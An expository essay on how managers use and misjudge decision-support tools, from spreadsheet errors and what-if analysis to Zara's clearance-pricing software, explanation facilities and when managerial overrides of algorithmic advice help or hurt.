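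After JPMorgan Chase lost money on credit derivatives in 2012, the bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that a spreadsheet used in a new risk model contained an error. The spreadsheet subtracted an old rate from a new one and then divided by their sum, when the modeller had intended to divide by their average. If the rate rose from 4 to 6, the change should be 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, but dividing by the sum gives 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The task force thought the mistake had probably halved the estimated volatility and so made the positions look less risky. The error did not cause the losses by itself, but it distorted a number that managers used to limit risk.

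An error like this goes unnoticed because 20% is as believable as 40%. Direct manipulation immediately shows how a change affects the result, but the formulas normally stay hidden behind their cells. The person most likely to look at a formula is its author, who already believes it is right.

### Testing what-if analysis

What-if analysis in an error-free spreadsheet should help managers because they can compare several plans before choosing one. Researchers including Fred Davis, Jeffrey Kottemann and William Remus tested this with a simulated factory, in which people had to schedule production without knowing future demand.

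Zakaria, Al-Sagoff and Ali@Ibrahim, in *The reliability and factor analysis validity of a new instrument*, describe a later version of such a task, which they programmed in Excel. In each period the player chooses a workforce and a production level, and the computer adds up three costs:

- changing the workforce: 60 × (old workforce − new workforce)²
- overtime or idle time: 0.5 × (5 × workforce − production)²
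- holding too much or too little stock: 0.02 × (closing stock − 300)²

The formulas come from a factory-planning problem that Herbert Simon and three colleagues published in 1960. Players do not see the formulas, but they can enter a guess at demand and a tentative plan, see the cost for that period, and try again. Demand starts at 2,500 units and rises by 100 each period, plus or minus a random amount of up to 200.

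In this example, the factory has 300 units in stock and 500 workers, who can make 2,500 units. A player who guesses that demand will be 2,600 and changes nothing will see a cost of 200. Hiring five workers and making 2,525 units would cost 1,612.5, so doing nothing looks cheaper in the what-if analysis. The table follows both plans for four periods, leaving out the random part of demand and carrying unfilled orders forward.

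| Period | Demand | Cost of keeping 500 workers | Cost of hiring five workers each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 200 | 1,612.5 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 1,800 | 2,512.5 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 7,200 | 5,550 |
| 4 | 2,900 | 20,000 | 12,750 |
| Total | | 29,200 | 22,425 |

Every figure the player read in the first period was correct, but the figures still favoured the worse plan because they covered only one period, while the costs built up over several. They also depended on the player's guess about demand. If demand in the first period turned out to be 2,800, doing nothing would cost 1,800, and experimenting with the inputs could not have shown in advance what demand would be.

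*What-if analysis and the illusion of control* (Davis, Kottemann and Remus, 1991), the first of the group's studies, found that what-if analysis improved the performance of about half the participants and worsened that of the rest. All but one believed that it had helped them, and participants held on to this belief even when their results showed that they had done worse with the tool.

Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, again compared what-if analysis with unaided decisions on a production schedule. According to the summary in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kotteman and colleagues, 1996), decision quality did not differ significantly, but participants rated what-if analysis as significantly more effective and took significantly longer when using it. Zakaria and colleagues add that people with the tool expressed more confidence in their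 control over demand, although nothing on their screen could influence it.

Davis and Kottemann reported a similar gap between performance and belief in two 1994 production-planning experiments. They also offered participants the recommendations of a simple but powerful decision rule, but participants saw no significant difference in effectiveness between the rule and what-if analysis. *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task* (Davis and Kottemann, 1995), a follow-up with 157 people, found that the rule vastly outperformed participants who were free to ignore it, and that these participants underestimated its usefulness.

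They then tried two remedies. Some participants received feedback comparing their total results with what the rule would have achieved, and this substantially raised their opinion of the rule, their use of it and their performance. Some read a description of the rule's benefits, which made them follow the rule more but improved performance only among those who had not received the feedback. So people were willing to give up some freedom once they saw how much it was hurting their results. A spreadsheet normally shows only the results of the plans the manager thought of, so the best of these looks good even if a simple rule would have beaten them all.

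### How far the results reach

An average difference of zero can mean that a tool does nothing, or that it helps some people and harms others. The 1991 study suggests the second. If half the participants improved, what-if analysis helped them, but nobody could tell from a participant's opinion of the tool whether that participant had improved.

Confidence was also a poor guide to performance in another experiment. In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, participants managed a company's liquid assets for 24 periods, and half of them could use a what-if tool. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in performance or confidence. But both the best and the worst quarter of performers with the tool were significantly more confident than their counterparts without it.

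Experiments on decision support systems more broadly have had mixed results. Ramon Aldag and Daniel Power (1986) tested computer-assisted decision analysis, which helps people structure a decision. Davis and colleagues list that experiment among several that found no difference in performance between people with and without support. Other experiments found improvements, and a few found harm, including a test of Little's decision calculus. Decision support does not always raise confidence either. Mathiyalakan (2008), in *An Examination of Decision Confidence and Illusion of Control*, notes that earlier researchers had found both overconfidence and underconfidence among users.

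Davis and his colleagues attributed the inflated belief in what-if analysis to an "illusion of control", a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In 1975 she reported that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had been given one. She argued that choice, effort and involvement improve results in games of skill, so people who exercise them in a game of chance expect more success than they should. On this view, the effort of typing plans into a model makes people feel that they control demand.

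The idea that choice gives people an illusion of control now looks less secure. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2020) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, expecting at the start to confirm the effect. In one, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 5.49 among those who picked and 5.45 among the others, no real difference. In another, people could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a number, and they bet 21 cents on average whether they had chosen the number or been given it.

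They also offered an explanation for the cases where choosing did seem to matter. Suppose some people believe that the middle of three tickets is luckier. If they can choose, they take it and report a good chance of winning. If they are given a ticket at random, most of them get a different one and report a lower chance. Choosing only matched these people with the ticket they already believed was luckier. In Langer's study, people may also have kept a ticket because they liked its picture or would have regretted seeing it win for someone else.

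This evidence weakens the explanation given for the gap between belief and performance in the planning experiments, but the gap itself remains. Nor does it show that users of what-if analysis judged it correctly, because Klusowski and colleagues studied choices between identical options, whereas a production planner's choices change the costs. Davis and colleagues had already suggested a second possible explanation in 1996, that people who have watched a model produce many good outcomes may find success easier to imagine and therefore think it more likely. They proposed an experiment to separate the two causes. Some participants would type in ten scenarios and others would only read them, and half of each group would see the predicted results.

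The two explanations have different implications for design. If typing in the scenarios inflates confidence, a system that enters them itself should reduce that confidence. If seeing many good results inflates it, automatic scenarios would make the problem worse, and showing how each plan could fail might help more.

### What the defenders of what-if tools can reply

In these experiments, people had a limited time to work on a problem with a known cost formula and a fixed goal, and researchers measured the resulting costs. Managers rarely work under such conditions. They often use a model to find out what the problem is, and Keen's review had listed insight and learning among the benefits. A manager who changes the price in a spreadsheet and sees profit collapse has learned how thin the margin is. That knowledge may be useful in a negotiation with a supplier a year later, a benefit that can't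 be measured in an experiment lasting one afternoon.

Spreadsheets can also help managers communicate, a benefit that is absent when someone does a task alone. Two managers who disagree about a plan can enter both versions and discover that they agree about costs and differ only about demand. The shared screen at Westinghouse had helped in much the same way.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits take time. In *Decision Support System Effectiveness* (1988), Ramesh Sharda, Steve Barr and James McDonnell had teams of students run companies in a business game for eight weeks. The teams with a decision support system made better decisions than the teams without one. They needed more time at first, but that difference later disappeared.

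The reply is a convincing criticism of one-off experiments, but a less convincing defence of managers' own opinion of their tools. In the 1991 study, people kept their favourable view of what-if analysis after seeing results that contradicted it, so they had not learned from those results. If learning is the benefit, managers who have used a model for six months should make better forecasts than before, even without the computer. A company could check this by having them write down their predictions, though few managers would do so without being asked.

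### Why people adopt a system

Davis is better known for the technology acceptance model, his theory of why people use software. The model, published in 1989 in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, is based on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much people think a system will improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how free of effort they think using it will be.

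Davis developed questionnaires for both beliefs and tested them in two studies with 152 users and four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated with people's use of the programs at 0.63 in the first study and 0.85 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ease of use correlated less strongly, at 0.45 and 0.59. Davis's analysis suggested that ease of use increases use mainly by making a program seem more useful. These correlations may be somewhat too high, because the same people reported both their beliefs and their use, and in the second study they were only predicting their use.

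A person can hold both of these beliefs about a system without good grounds. One ordering program might show only a number and an "accept" button, while another shows the number, the demand forecast behind it and a warning that the forecast has been wrong for three weeks. Shop managers would probably find the first program easier, and the technology acceptance model would predict that they use it more. But the ease of placing an order has no necessary connection with whether the order is right. Managers who use the second program have more reason to trust it when no warning appears.

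Perceived usefulness comes closer to trust, since it is a belief that the system will serve a purpose, but it can differ from actual usefulness, as Davis's own experiments with what-if analysis showed. Davis and colleagues argued in 1991 that if people adopt whatever they think improves their performance, and they are wrong about what-if analysis, they may keep using it for a long time to their own disadvantage. A company that measures a new system's success by how many managers log in would not notice this problem.

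### Tables, graphs and dashboards

Managers can also misjudge a correct number because of how it is displayed. For decades, researchers compared graphs with tables and got contradictory results. Iris Vessey argued in *Cognitive Fit* (1991) that the results conflicted because neither format is better in general, and that people work faster and more accurately when the format emphasises the same kind of information as the task.

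A manager at a washing-machine factory might have two years of monthly sales and production figures in both a table and a graph. To report how many machines the factory sold last April, the manager can read the exact figure, 5,500, from one cell of the table. Estimating it from the height of a line on the graph might give 5,400. The graph is better for checking whether sales are pulling away from production, because the manager can see the gap between the two lines widen. Using the table would mean subtracting 24 pairs of numbers, remembering the differences and comparing them. When the format doesn't match the task, people have to work out relationships from exact values, or exact values from relationships, in their heads, which takes time and causes mistakes.

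Vessey's theory works best for simple tasks such as spotting a trend or looking up an exact figure. A real decision often involves both, because a manager who notices a trend then needs the figure to act on it. Stohr and White had already recommended in 1982 that systems offer several views of the same information, such as tables and graphs.

Dashboards put that recommendation on one screen. In the 2000s Stephen Few, a consultant on data display, defined a dashboard as a visual display of the most important information for reaching one or more objectives, arranged on a single screen so that people can monitor it at a glance. The executive information systems of the 1980s gave a few senior people something similar. Dashboards brought it to managers at every level, usually with figures that update automatically and filters that anyone can use. A regional manager who sees sales fall can select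 one region, then one product, and find within a minute that a single item accounts for most of the drop.

Managers often have less control over the calculation in a dashboard than in a spreadsheet. Analysts typically define the measures and connect the data, which reduces the number of private, unchecked formulas but makes managers depend again on other people's definitions. Filtering shows what happened in one part of the business, but it cannot answer a what-if question, such as what would happen at another price, unless someone has built a model into the dashboard.

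The main risk for the user is having too much to look at. Suppose a dashboard has 40 independent indicators, each of which turns red when it leaves its normal range, and this happens by chance on 5% of days. On a day when nothing is wrong, the probability that at least one is red is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and on average two will be red. A manager who investigates every red indicator will waste a lot of time, but may miss a real problem after learning to ignore them. Widening the normal range so that chance triggers each indicator on only 0.27% of days cuts the probability of a false alarm to about 10% a day, but real problems will then have to grow larger before anyone sees them.

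Filters multiply the opportunities for such mistakes. With 10 regions, 12 products and 4 types of customer, a manager can look at 480 combinations, and at the 5% threshold about 24 of them will look unusual by chance. Emanuel Zgraggen and colleagues tested how people handle this in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018). Participants explored artificial data in which the researchers knew which patterns were real, and more than 60% of the participants' reported insights were false. A manager who finds that one product sells badly to small firms in the north can guard against this by checking whether the pattern persists in next month's figures, but if it is real, the response will come a month later.

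## Do feedback and explanations on the screen help managers tell good advice from bad?

Managers exploring a dashboard have to decide which patterns are real, while those using a recommendation system have to decide which recommendations to accept and may see only a price or an order quantity. Designers have tried to help with feedback, which shows managers how their decisions turned out, and explanations, which give the reasons behind a recommendation.

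Companies often judge feedback and explanations by how often managers follow the advice, but that rate can rise for good and bad advice alike. Suppose 80 of a system's 100 recommendations are right, and a manager who can't tell which ones accepts 60% of both the right and the wrong recommendations. A new screen makes the advice more persuasive, and the manager now accepts 80% of both. A different screen gives reasons that the manager can check, which raises acceptance of right recommendations to 75% and lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 30%. The table again assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a right one always causes an error.

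| Screen | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Adherence | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 56 |
| Persuasive | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Checkable | 60 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 66% | 74 |

The checkable screen leads to the best decisions, but a company that judged the screens by adherence would choose the persuasive one. The persuasive screen still leads to more right decisions than the original because most of the advice is right. If only 20 of the 100 recommendations were right, the same rise in adherence would cut the number of right decisions from 44 to 32.

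### Clearance prices at Zara

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) provides some of the most detailed evidence from a real company. It examines how managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, responded to software that recommended clearance prices, using company records of seven sales campaigns from winter 2010 to winter 2013. The number of countries in the data grew from 56 to 84 over that period.

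Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country, supported by a small committee, sets the prices and usually revises them every week. Each decision covers a price category, which is a group of products of the same kind (such as women's basic tops) that share a price. Prices cannot rise during the sale, and two categories that reach the same price must keep matching prices until it ends.

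Before the software arrived, managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales. It included a figure that Zara called "rotation", the time until a category would sell out:

weeks until sold out = remaining stock ÷ current weekly sales

Managers usually cut a price when the stock looked likely to last past the end of the sale, or when they wanted to merge two categories to have fewer prices to set. They generally aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

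This rule works well for clearing stock, but Zara wanted to maximise revenue. Suppose a manager has 200 coats and ten weeks left, and sells 15 coats a week at €40. The coats would take more than 13 weeks to sell out, so a manager following the rule would cut the price. Suppose also that cutting it to €28 would raise sales to 20 a week.

| | Keep the price at €40 | Cut the price to €28 |
|---|---|---|
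| Coats sold in ten weeks | 150 | 200 |
| Share of stock sold | 75% | 100% |
| Revenue | €6,000 | €5,600 |

The old report makes the cut look better, although the cut loses €400. The real loss would be a little larger if the company could still get something for the 50 unsold coats.

The new system forecast demand and searched for the prices that would earn the most revenue within Zara's pricing rules. *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast-fashion retailer* (Gallien and Caro, 2012) describes a controlled field experiment with the system in all Belgian and Irish stores in 2008. The system raised clearance revenue by about 6% (5.8% in the later paper). Caro had helped design the system before studying its use, so he had some stake in its success, but the pilot is still much stronger evidence than most companies have about their software.

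### Why managers kept cutting prices

Zara left the final decision on prices to its managers. In countries where it owned the stores, managers had to use the system but could override any price. Franchise managers could ignore it. Because managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, and the pilot had gone well, Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without being forced to.

They followed far fewer than the company had hoped. The table shows what managers did with the recommendations in the winter 2010 campaign.

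| Manager's decision | Own-store countries | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the system had recommended leaving unchanged. The median weekly markdown was zero in the system's recommendations and almost 20% in managers' decisions.

Managers' overrides followed the old rule. For each extra week a category would take to sell out, the probability of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points in own-store countries and 1.0 in franchise countries. The overrides also became larger. Managers who overrode the advice typically ended up with one fewer price category in a product group than the system had recommended.

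Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca partly blame the screen. Its designers had modelled it on the old reports, so it still prominently displayed stock levels, the sell-out date and the share of stock sold. Managers can count unsold coats, whereas end-of-season revenue is a forecast.

The screen showed that forecast and updated it whenever a manager entered a different price. In the example, a manager who typed €28 could have seen expected revenue fall from €6,000 to €5,600. But this comparison only persuades a manager who trusts the forecast. A manager who doubts the recommended price has the same reason to doubt the forecast, since both come from the same model.

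Workload affected the two groups in opposite ways. With each additional price category in a product group, own-store managers became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, and their overrides grew larger. They seem to have simplified the task by merging prices, as they used to. Franchise managers became 1.5 percentage points less likely to override, though this result was statistically weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers relied on the system for the harder problems. The own-store managers all worked at Zara's headquarters in Spain, where comparison with colleagues may have made them want to prove their worth under pressure. Nobody tested that explanation directly.

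The franchise managers' response may have been better, because an optimising program should have the greatest advantage on a problem with many interacting prices. It could also mean that busy people stop checking, in which case the managers would accept a mistaken price just as readily.

Adherence figures alone do not show whether these overrides were mistakes. The pilot compared average results under the new and old processes in two countries, which does not prove that every rejected recommendation was better than the manager's price. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca accept that managers sometimes know about a trend or a special day that the system has missed. A manager might also want to clear space for the new season, though the researchers found no conflict between the system's goal and the managers' costs or incentives. But the overrides mostly resembled a rule that the system had already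 outperformed, so many of the extra markdowns probably reduced revenue.

### Two changes to the screen

Zara changed the screen twice to draw attention to revenue. In the summer 2011 campaign it added the company's main measure of a clearance sale, which it called Y:

Y = 100 × clearance revenue ÷ value of the initial stock at regular prices

If the 200 coats had a regular price of €60, the initial stock was worth €12,000. Keeping the price at €40 gives a Y of 50, and cutting it to €28 gives about 47. Managers could now see Y for each product group up to the current week.

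A manager who reads "50" still cannot tell whether that is good. In summer 2012 Zara therefore added a reference point, the manager's own Y for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. The screen also showed the previous year's final figure. The old stock and sales reports stayed at the top.

Showing Y alone did not significantly affect adherence. After Zara added the reference point, adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store countries, from the 46.4% baseline.

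That estimate comes from a method called difference-in-differences. Zara gave every manager the new screen at the same time, so no group went without it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used own-store managers as the comparison group because they had given feedback on the interface and helped to improve it, while the changes came to franchise managers from outside. The calculation is

effect = change in franchise adherence − change in own-store adherence

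If adherence had risen from 50% to 62% in franchise stores and from 62% to 64% in own stores, for example, the estimated effect would be 12 − 2, or 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed adherence equally in both groups, such as a better demand forecast.

The method assumes that adherence in the two groups would have moved in parallel if the screen had stayed the same, which may not be true here. Franchise managers started with lower adherence and had more room to rise, so they might have been catching up anyway, although the analysis accounted for how many campaigns each manager had used the system for. The two changes also came only a year apart, so some of the rise after the second could be a delayed effect of the first, as managers got used to Y.

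The estimate could also be too low, because own-store managers saw the new screen too and any effect on them is subtracted from it. UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* adds that own-store managers had begun to consider Y before it appeared on the screen. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call their results on the two changes preliminary and recommend controlled experiments.

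They also divided franchise managers into quarters by their earlier adherence. After the second change, adherence rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter and 5.5 points in the next, stayed flat in the third, and fell by 4.7 points in the highest. Regression to the mean, rather than the new figure, could account for some of this pattern. Managers whose adherence is unusually low or high in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next, even if nothing changes. In the top quarter, adherence had also fallen by 16 points after the first change.

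By winter 2013, adherence and the revenue measure Y had both risen overall, and the franchise countries had moved close to the own-store countries on both. The published graphs hide the values of Y to protect Zara's data, and there is no estimate of how much revenue the new screen added. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more often from the advice brought in less revenue. The advice may have been better than their own decisions, but weak demand in a country could also have both reduced revenue and made managers anxious enough to cut prices.

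This evidence and the pilot together make it likely that higher adherence was an improvement at Zara, but they do not show that managers became better at spotting bad recommendations. Managers can see from a comparison with last year's Y that a season is going well, but not which of this week's 200 prices is wrong. The comparison can also mislead them, since a cold January can raise coat sales even if the prices are wrong. Adherence still averaged below 70% after both changes, and nobody has published how many of the remaining overrides were justified.

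### Feedback on a manager's own reasoning

To recognise a bad recommendation, a manager needs some idea of how the system reaches its advice and where that reasoning could fail. In *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations* (2009), Ujwal Kayande, Arnaud De Bruyn and colleagues studied how feedback could help managers understand the system's reasoning. They started from the gap between a manager's mental model, or idea of what drives results, and the system's model. When the two disagree, managers usually follow their own, even if the system is known to perform better.

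*Using Feedback to Build Trust*, an account from De Bruyn's business school, ESSEC, describes the experiment. Participants played marketing managers at a disaster-relief charity and chose whom to ask for money. Some were MBA students with direct marketing experience, and others managed marketing for real charities. They rated 20 people from a database of 200,000 fictional donors on a scale from 0 to 100. How promising a donor was depended on how recently, how often and how much the person had given, and on the person's age. Participants knew the direction of each effect but not the formula.

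After each round, the system predicted how much money the participant's ratings would raise. Some participants also received one or both of two further kinds of feedback:

- Upside-potential feedback showed the most that perfectly accurate ratings could have raised.
- Corrective feedback told participants which facts they were weighting too heavily or too lightly.

For example, a manager might prefer a donor who gave €200 four years ago to one who gave €20 last month. Upside-potential feedback might show that the manager's choices would raise €40,000 when €55,000 was possible. This gives the manager a reason to try harder but doesn't show what to change. Corrective feedback might be a message such as "you give too much weight to the amount and too little to how recent the gift was". The manager can follow that instruction without understanding it, and may not bother to remember it.

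Participants rated the same 20 donors ten times and then rated 20 new ones, to test whether they had learned something they could apply elsewhere or had only adjusted their answers to the first list. The researchers also used the ratings to work out how much weight each participant gave to each fact. Participants' learning lasted only when they received both kinds of feedback together, and those who learned this way thought more highly of the system.

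The feedback on Zara's screen was closer to upside-potential feedback, but weaker, because it compared managers' results with their own from the previous year and not with the best possible result. The screen did not show managers that they were paying too much attention to stock. If the donor experiment is a good guide, they may have accepted more recommendations without changing their view of how clearance pricing works.

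The donor result appears to conflict with Davis and Kottemann's production-planning experiment, where showing planners how much better a decision rule would have done was enough to improve their results. But the planners could adopt the rule's answer, whereas the charity managers had to produce their own ratings. Showing people what they are losing may be enough to make them accept better advice, but they seem to need more than that to learn why it is better.

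The donor experiment also made the system right by design. Participants were learning the same formula that determined how promising the donors were, so bringing their judgments closer to the system's always made them more accurate. A real system's model can be out of date. If a charity's donors switch from occasional gifts to automatic monthly payments, the date of the last gift will be a much weaker sign of their enthusiasm, and corrective feedback based on the old formula will teach managers the wrong weights, though they would probably still rate the system highly.

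Companies would also struggle to provide this feedback. A charity, for example, never finds out what the people it didn't write to would have given, so it cannot calculate the best possible result. The experimenters chose a laboratory task because immediate, reliable feedback is hard to obtain in practice.

### Explanations in expert systems

Feedback usually arrives after the decision, but an explanation can come with the recommendation. Researchers first built elaborate explanations into expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and nonexperts would be more likely to accept such a program if it could explain its actions.

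When MYCIN asked a question about the patient, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the goal that rule served, and so on to the top of the chain of reasoning. HOW worked in the other direction, showing the rules that led to a particular conclusion.

The same commands could help a shop manager. Suppose an ordering system recommends buying no umbrellas. The manager types HOW and sees the rule "if the season ends within six weeks, do not reorder seasonal goods", with an end date of 30 April. A manager who knows that the shop sells umbrellas all year can see that the system has wrongly treated them as seasonal, and has good grounds to override the recommendation. The Zara screen did not give this kind of help, since it showed no reason for any particular price.

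However, a list of rules can leave out the reasons for them. Clancey later used MYCIN's explanations in a teaching program called GUIDON and was surprised by how little they helped students. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The program could display that rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. Without knowing the reason, a doctor can't judge whether an exception makes sense when an infection threatens the child's life, and can only obey the rule or ignore it.

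*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested whether the type of explanation mattered. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered three types of explanation. Such a system might conclude, for example, that a company has set aside too little money for unpaid bills.

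| Type of explanation | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The steps that led to the conclusion | "Overdue bills rose from 10% to 18% of the total, but the reserve stayed at 3%." |
| Justification | The reason a step is sound | "The longer a bill goes unpaid, the less likely the customer is to pay it." |
| Strategy | The overall plan for solving the problem | "The system checks overdue bills first, and then compares the reserve with past losses." |

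In Ye and Johnson's study, which drew on a theoretical model of argument, explanations made auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justification changed their views the most. This fits the experience with MYCIN, whose traces had left out the reasons behind its rules.

The experiment had a small sample of twenty auditors and measured their belief in the conclusions. A good justification can also persuade people of a wrong conclusion. For example, a system might conclude that overdue bills are unlikely to be paid because old bills are generally harder to collect, even though these bills all belong to a government department that always pays late but in full. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to other fields where decisions are matters of judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Many management decisions fit that description, but a persuasive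 mistake in such decisions is also likely to go unnoticed. The same concern applies to systems that give explanations in conversation.

Shirley Gregor and Izak Benbasat reviewed the research on explanations in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems* (1999) and concluded that suitably designed explanations improved users' performance and learning as well as their opinion of a system. The two researchers favored explanations of the case at hand over general ones. Because users would not consult explanations that took too much effort to reach, they recommended showing explanations automatically where this would not get in the way, or putting them behind a link. Explanations in MYCIN took a lot of effort to reach by this standard, since a busy user had to suspect a problem before typing WHY.

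Arnold, Herbert and colleagues note in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* that expertise affects which explanations people choose and why they seek them. They criticised earlier experiments for relying on simulated systems that generally provided explanations only after the recommendation. A manager who has already seen the recommendation may read the explanation mainly for reasons to agree or disagree with it.

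### When an opaque algorithm led to better decisions

In a field experiment at a fashion company, managers did better with an algorithm they could not follow than with an equally good one they could. This is evidence against the idea that explanations help managers judge advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that recommended how many products to send to each store. MIT Sloan's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

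Employees received recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales for half of their decisions, and from a machine-learning model for the other half. The model found patterns in 16 weeks of sales and in information about promotions and holidays. Employees could work out how the weighted average was calculated, but not how the model reached its recommendations. They accepted more recommendations from the model. When the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the weighted average led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue.

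The researchers then interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, and proposed a mechanism they call "overconfident troubleshooting". When a recommendation surprised employees, they looked for its cause. With the simple algorithm, they could find a cause, build an explanation around it and overrule the advice, because they overestimated how well they understood the process.

Suppose a store sold 4, 6 and 11 handbags in the last three weeks, and the algorithm gives these weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. It forecasts

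0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 11 = 8.1

and recommends sending eight bags. The employee sees that the 11 is driving the result, decides that a coach party must have visited that week, and sends five. If there really was a coach party, the interpretable algorithm has helped the employee correct a mistake. If the bag is simply becoming popular, the shelf will be empty by the weekend. With the opaque model the employee would see only the number eight and have nothing to build a story on.

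However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of interpretability. The opaque model also used more data, and employees knew that respected coworkers had helped develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues think this "social proofing" also led employees to accept the model's advice, since they could rely on their coworkers' judgement when unsure of their own. They attribute the difference to the combination of coworkers' involvement and employees' inability to question the model. The difference appeared in conditions that employees saw as highly uncertain, so it may not apply to routine decisions.

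The result supports hiding the reasoning only when the advice is good. If employees had trusted their colleagues just as much and been unable to examine the calculation, they would probably also have accepted more recommendations from a faulty model. A company that hides the reasoning makes the system's errors harder for employees to find, so it has to find them by other means.

*Attribution and Persuasion* (2024), a theoretical paper, reaches a different conclusion about accuracy. In its model, an uninterpretable system can be more persuasive than an interpretable one, but usually with some loss of accuracy. If the person and the designer want the same thing, hiding information can only make the decision worse. That argument assumes people draw sensible conclusions from what they see. The employees at Tapestry apparently did not, at least on average, which could explain why less information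 led to better results there.

People can also misread an accurate explanation. A common method lists the facts that raised or lowered a prediction, as in "predicted sales are low mainly because this shop is in a small town". *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), which reports another field experiment, argues that people read such lists as statements about causes, so their earlier beliefs influence the decision. A manager who thinks small towns have loyal customers may raise the forecast. But the model may have used town size only because small towns tend to have small shops, in which case customer loyalty is not a reason to raise it.

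Understanding how an algorithm works does seem to help people use its advice, but merely believing that they understand it does not. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes a hiring experiment that tested whether participants understood how the algorithm generated its recommendations. The 585 people who answered every question correctly and the 376 who made at least one mistake did equally well with an ordinary predictive algorithm. Only the first group improved further with three other designs, which required them to work out when a recommendation was likely to be wrong, given what they knew about the applicant. The experiment did not assign understanding at random, so the first group may simply have been more careful.

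Many people cannot tell good advice from bad, and a better screen may not help. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) had people recruited online make predictions with the help of a risk-assessment algorithm. Under every condition they tried, participants could not effectively judge the accuracy of the algorithm or of their own predictions, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. Managers with years of experience in their own business might do better than these participants. A company could test this by asking its managers, before they use the system for real decisions, to predict what it will recommend in a few invented cases, including some where it ought to fail.

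## When do managers' overrides improve the result?

A company can change how far managers may depart from the system's advice, instead of improving the screen that shows it. Zara let its managers override any price, while other companies allow only a few overrides or none. The best rule depends on how managers use knowledge that the system lacks.

Some argue that managers should have the last word because they always have some information that the system lacks. For example, a shop manager may hear that the bridge into town will close next week, which no sales record shows. Similarly, Costello, Down and Mehta point out that much of the research on banks holds that loan officers put effort into investigating projects and that a credit model may not easily replicate their expertise.

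Others argue that discretion mostly adds error. The same shop manager may cut an order because last week was slow, although one slow week means little. People who hold this view can accept that managers sometimes know better, but they doubt that managers override mainly in those cases. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, overrides improve the result only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

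### Stock decisions

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) describes a trial at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's merchants, the managers who decide what it stocks, could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but the overrides increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones.

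A likely reason is that new parts have short sales histories. A merchant may know that a car model has become popular and will soon need repairs, while the tool has only a few months of sales data. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the records already contain most of what anyone could know.

In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines. They randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules for changing the system's restocking decisions. The table compares the two rules that allowed overrides with the rule that allowed none.

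| Rule | Stock | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No loss |

Holding less stock saves money, but any sales lost as a result usually cost more. For example, a business might have yearly sales of $10 million, a profit margin of 30% and $1 million of stock, which costs 20% of its value a year to hold. Unrestricted overrides would save it about $3,900 in holding costs but lose it about $35,700 in profit. The limit of two would save it about $2,600 without losing any sales.

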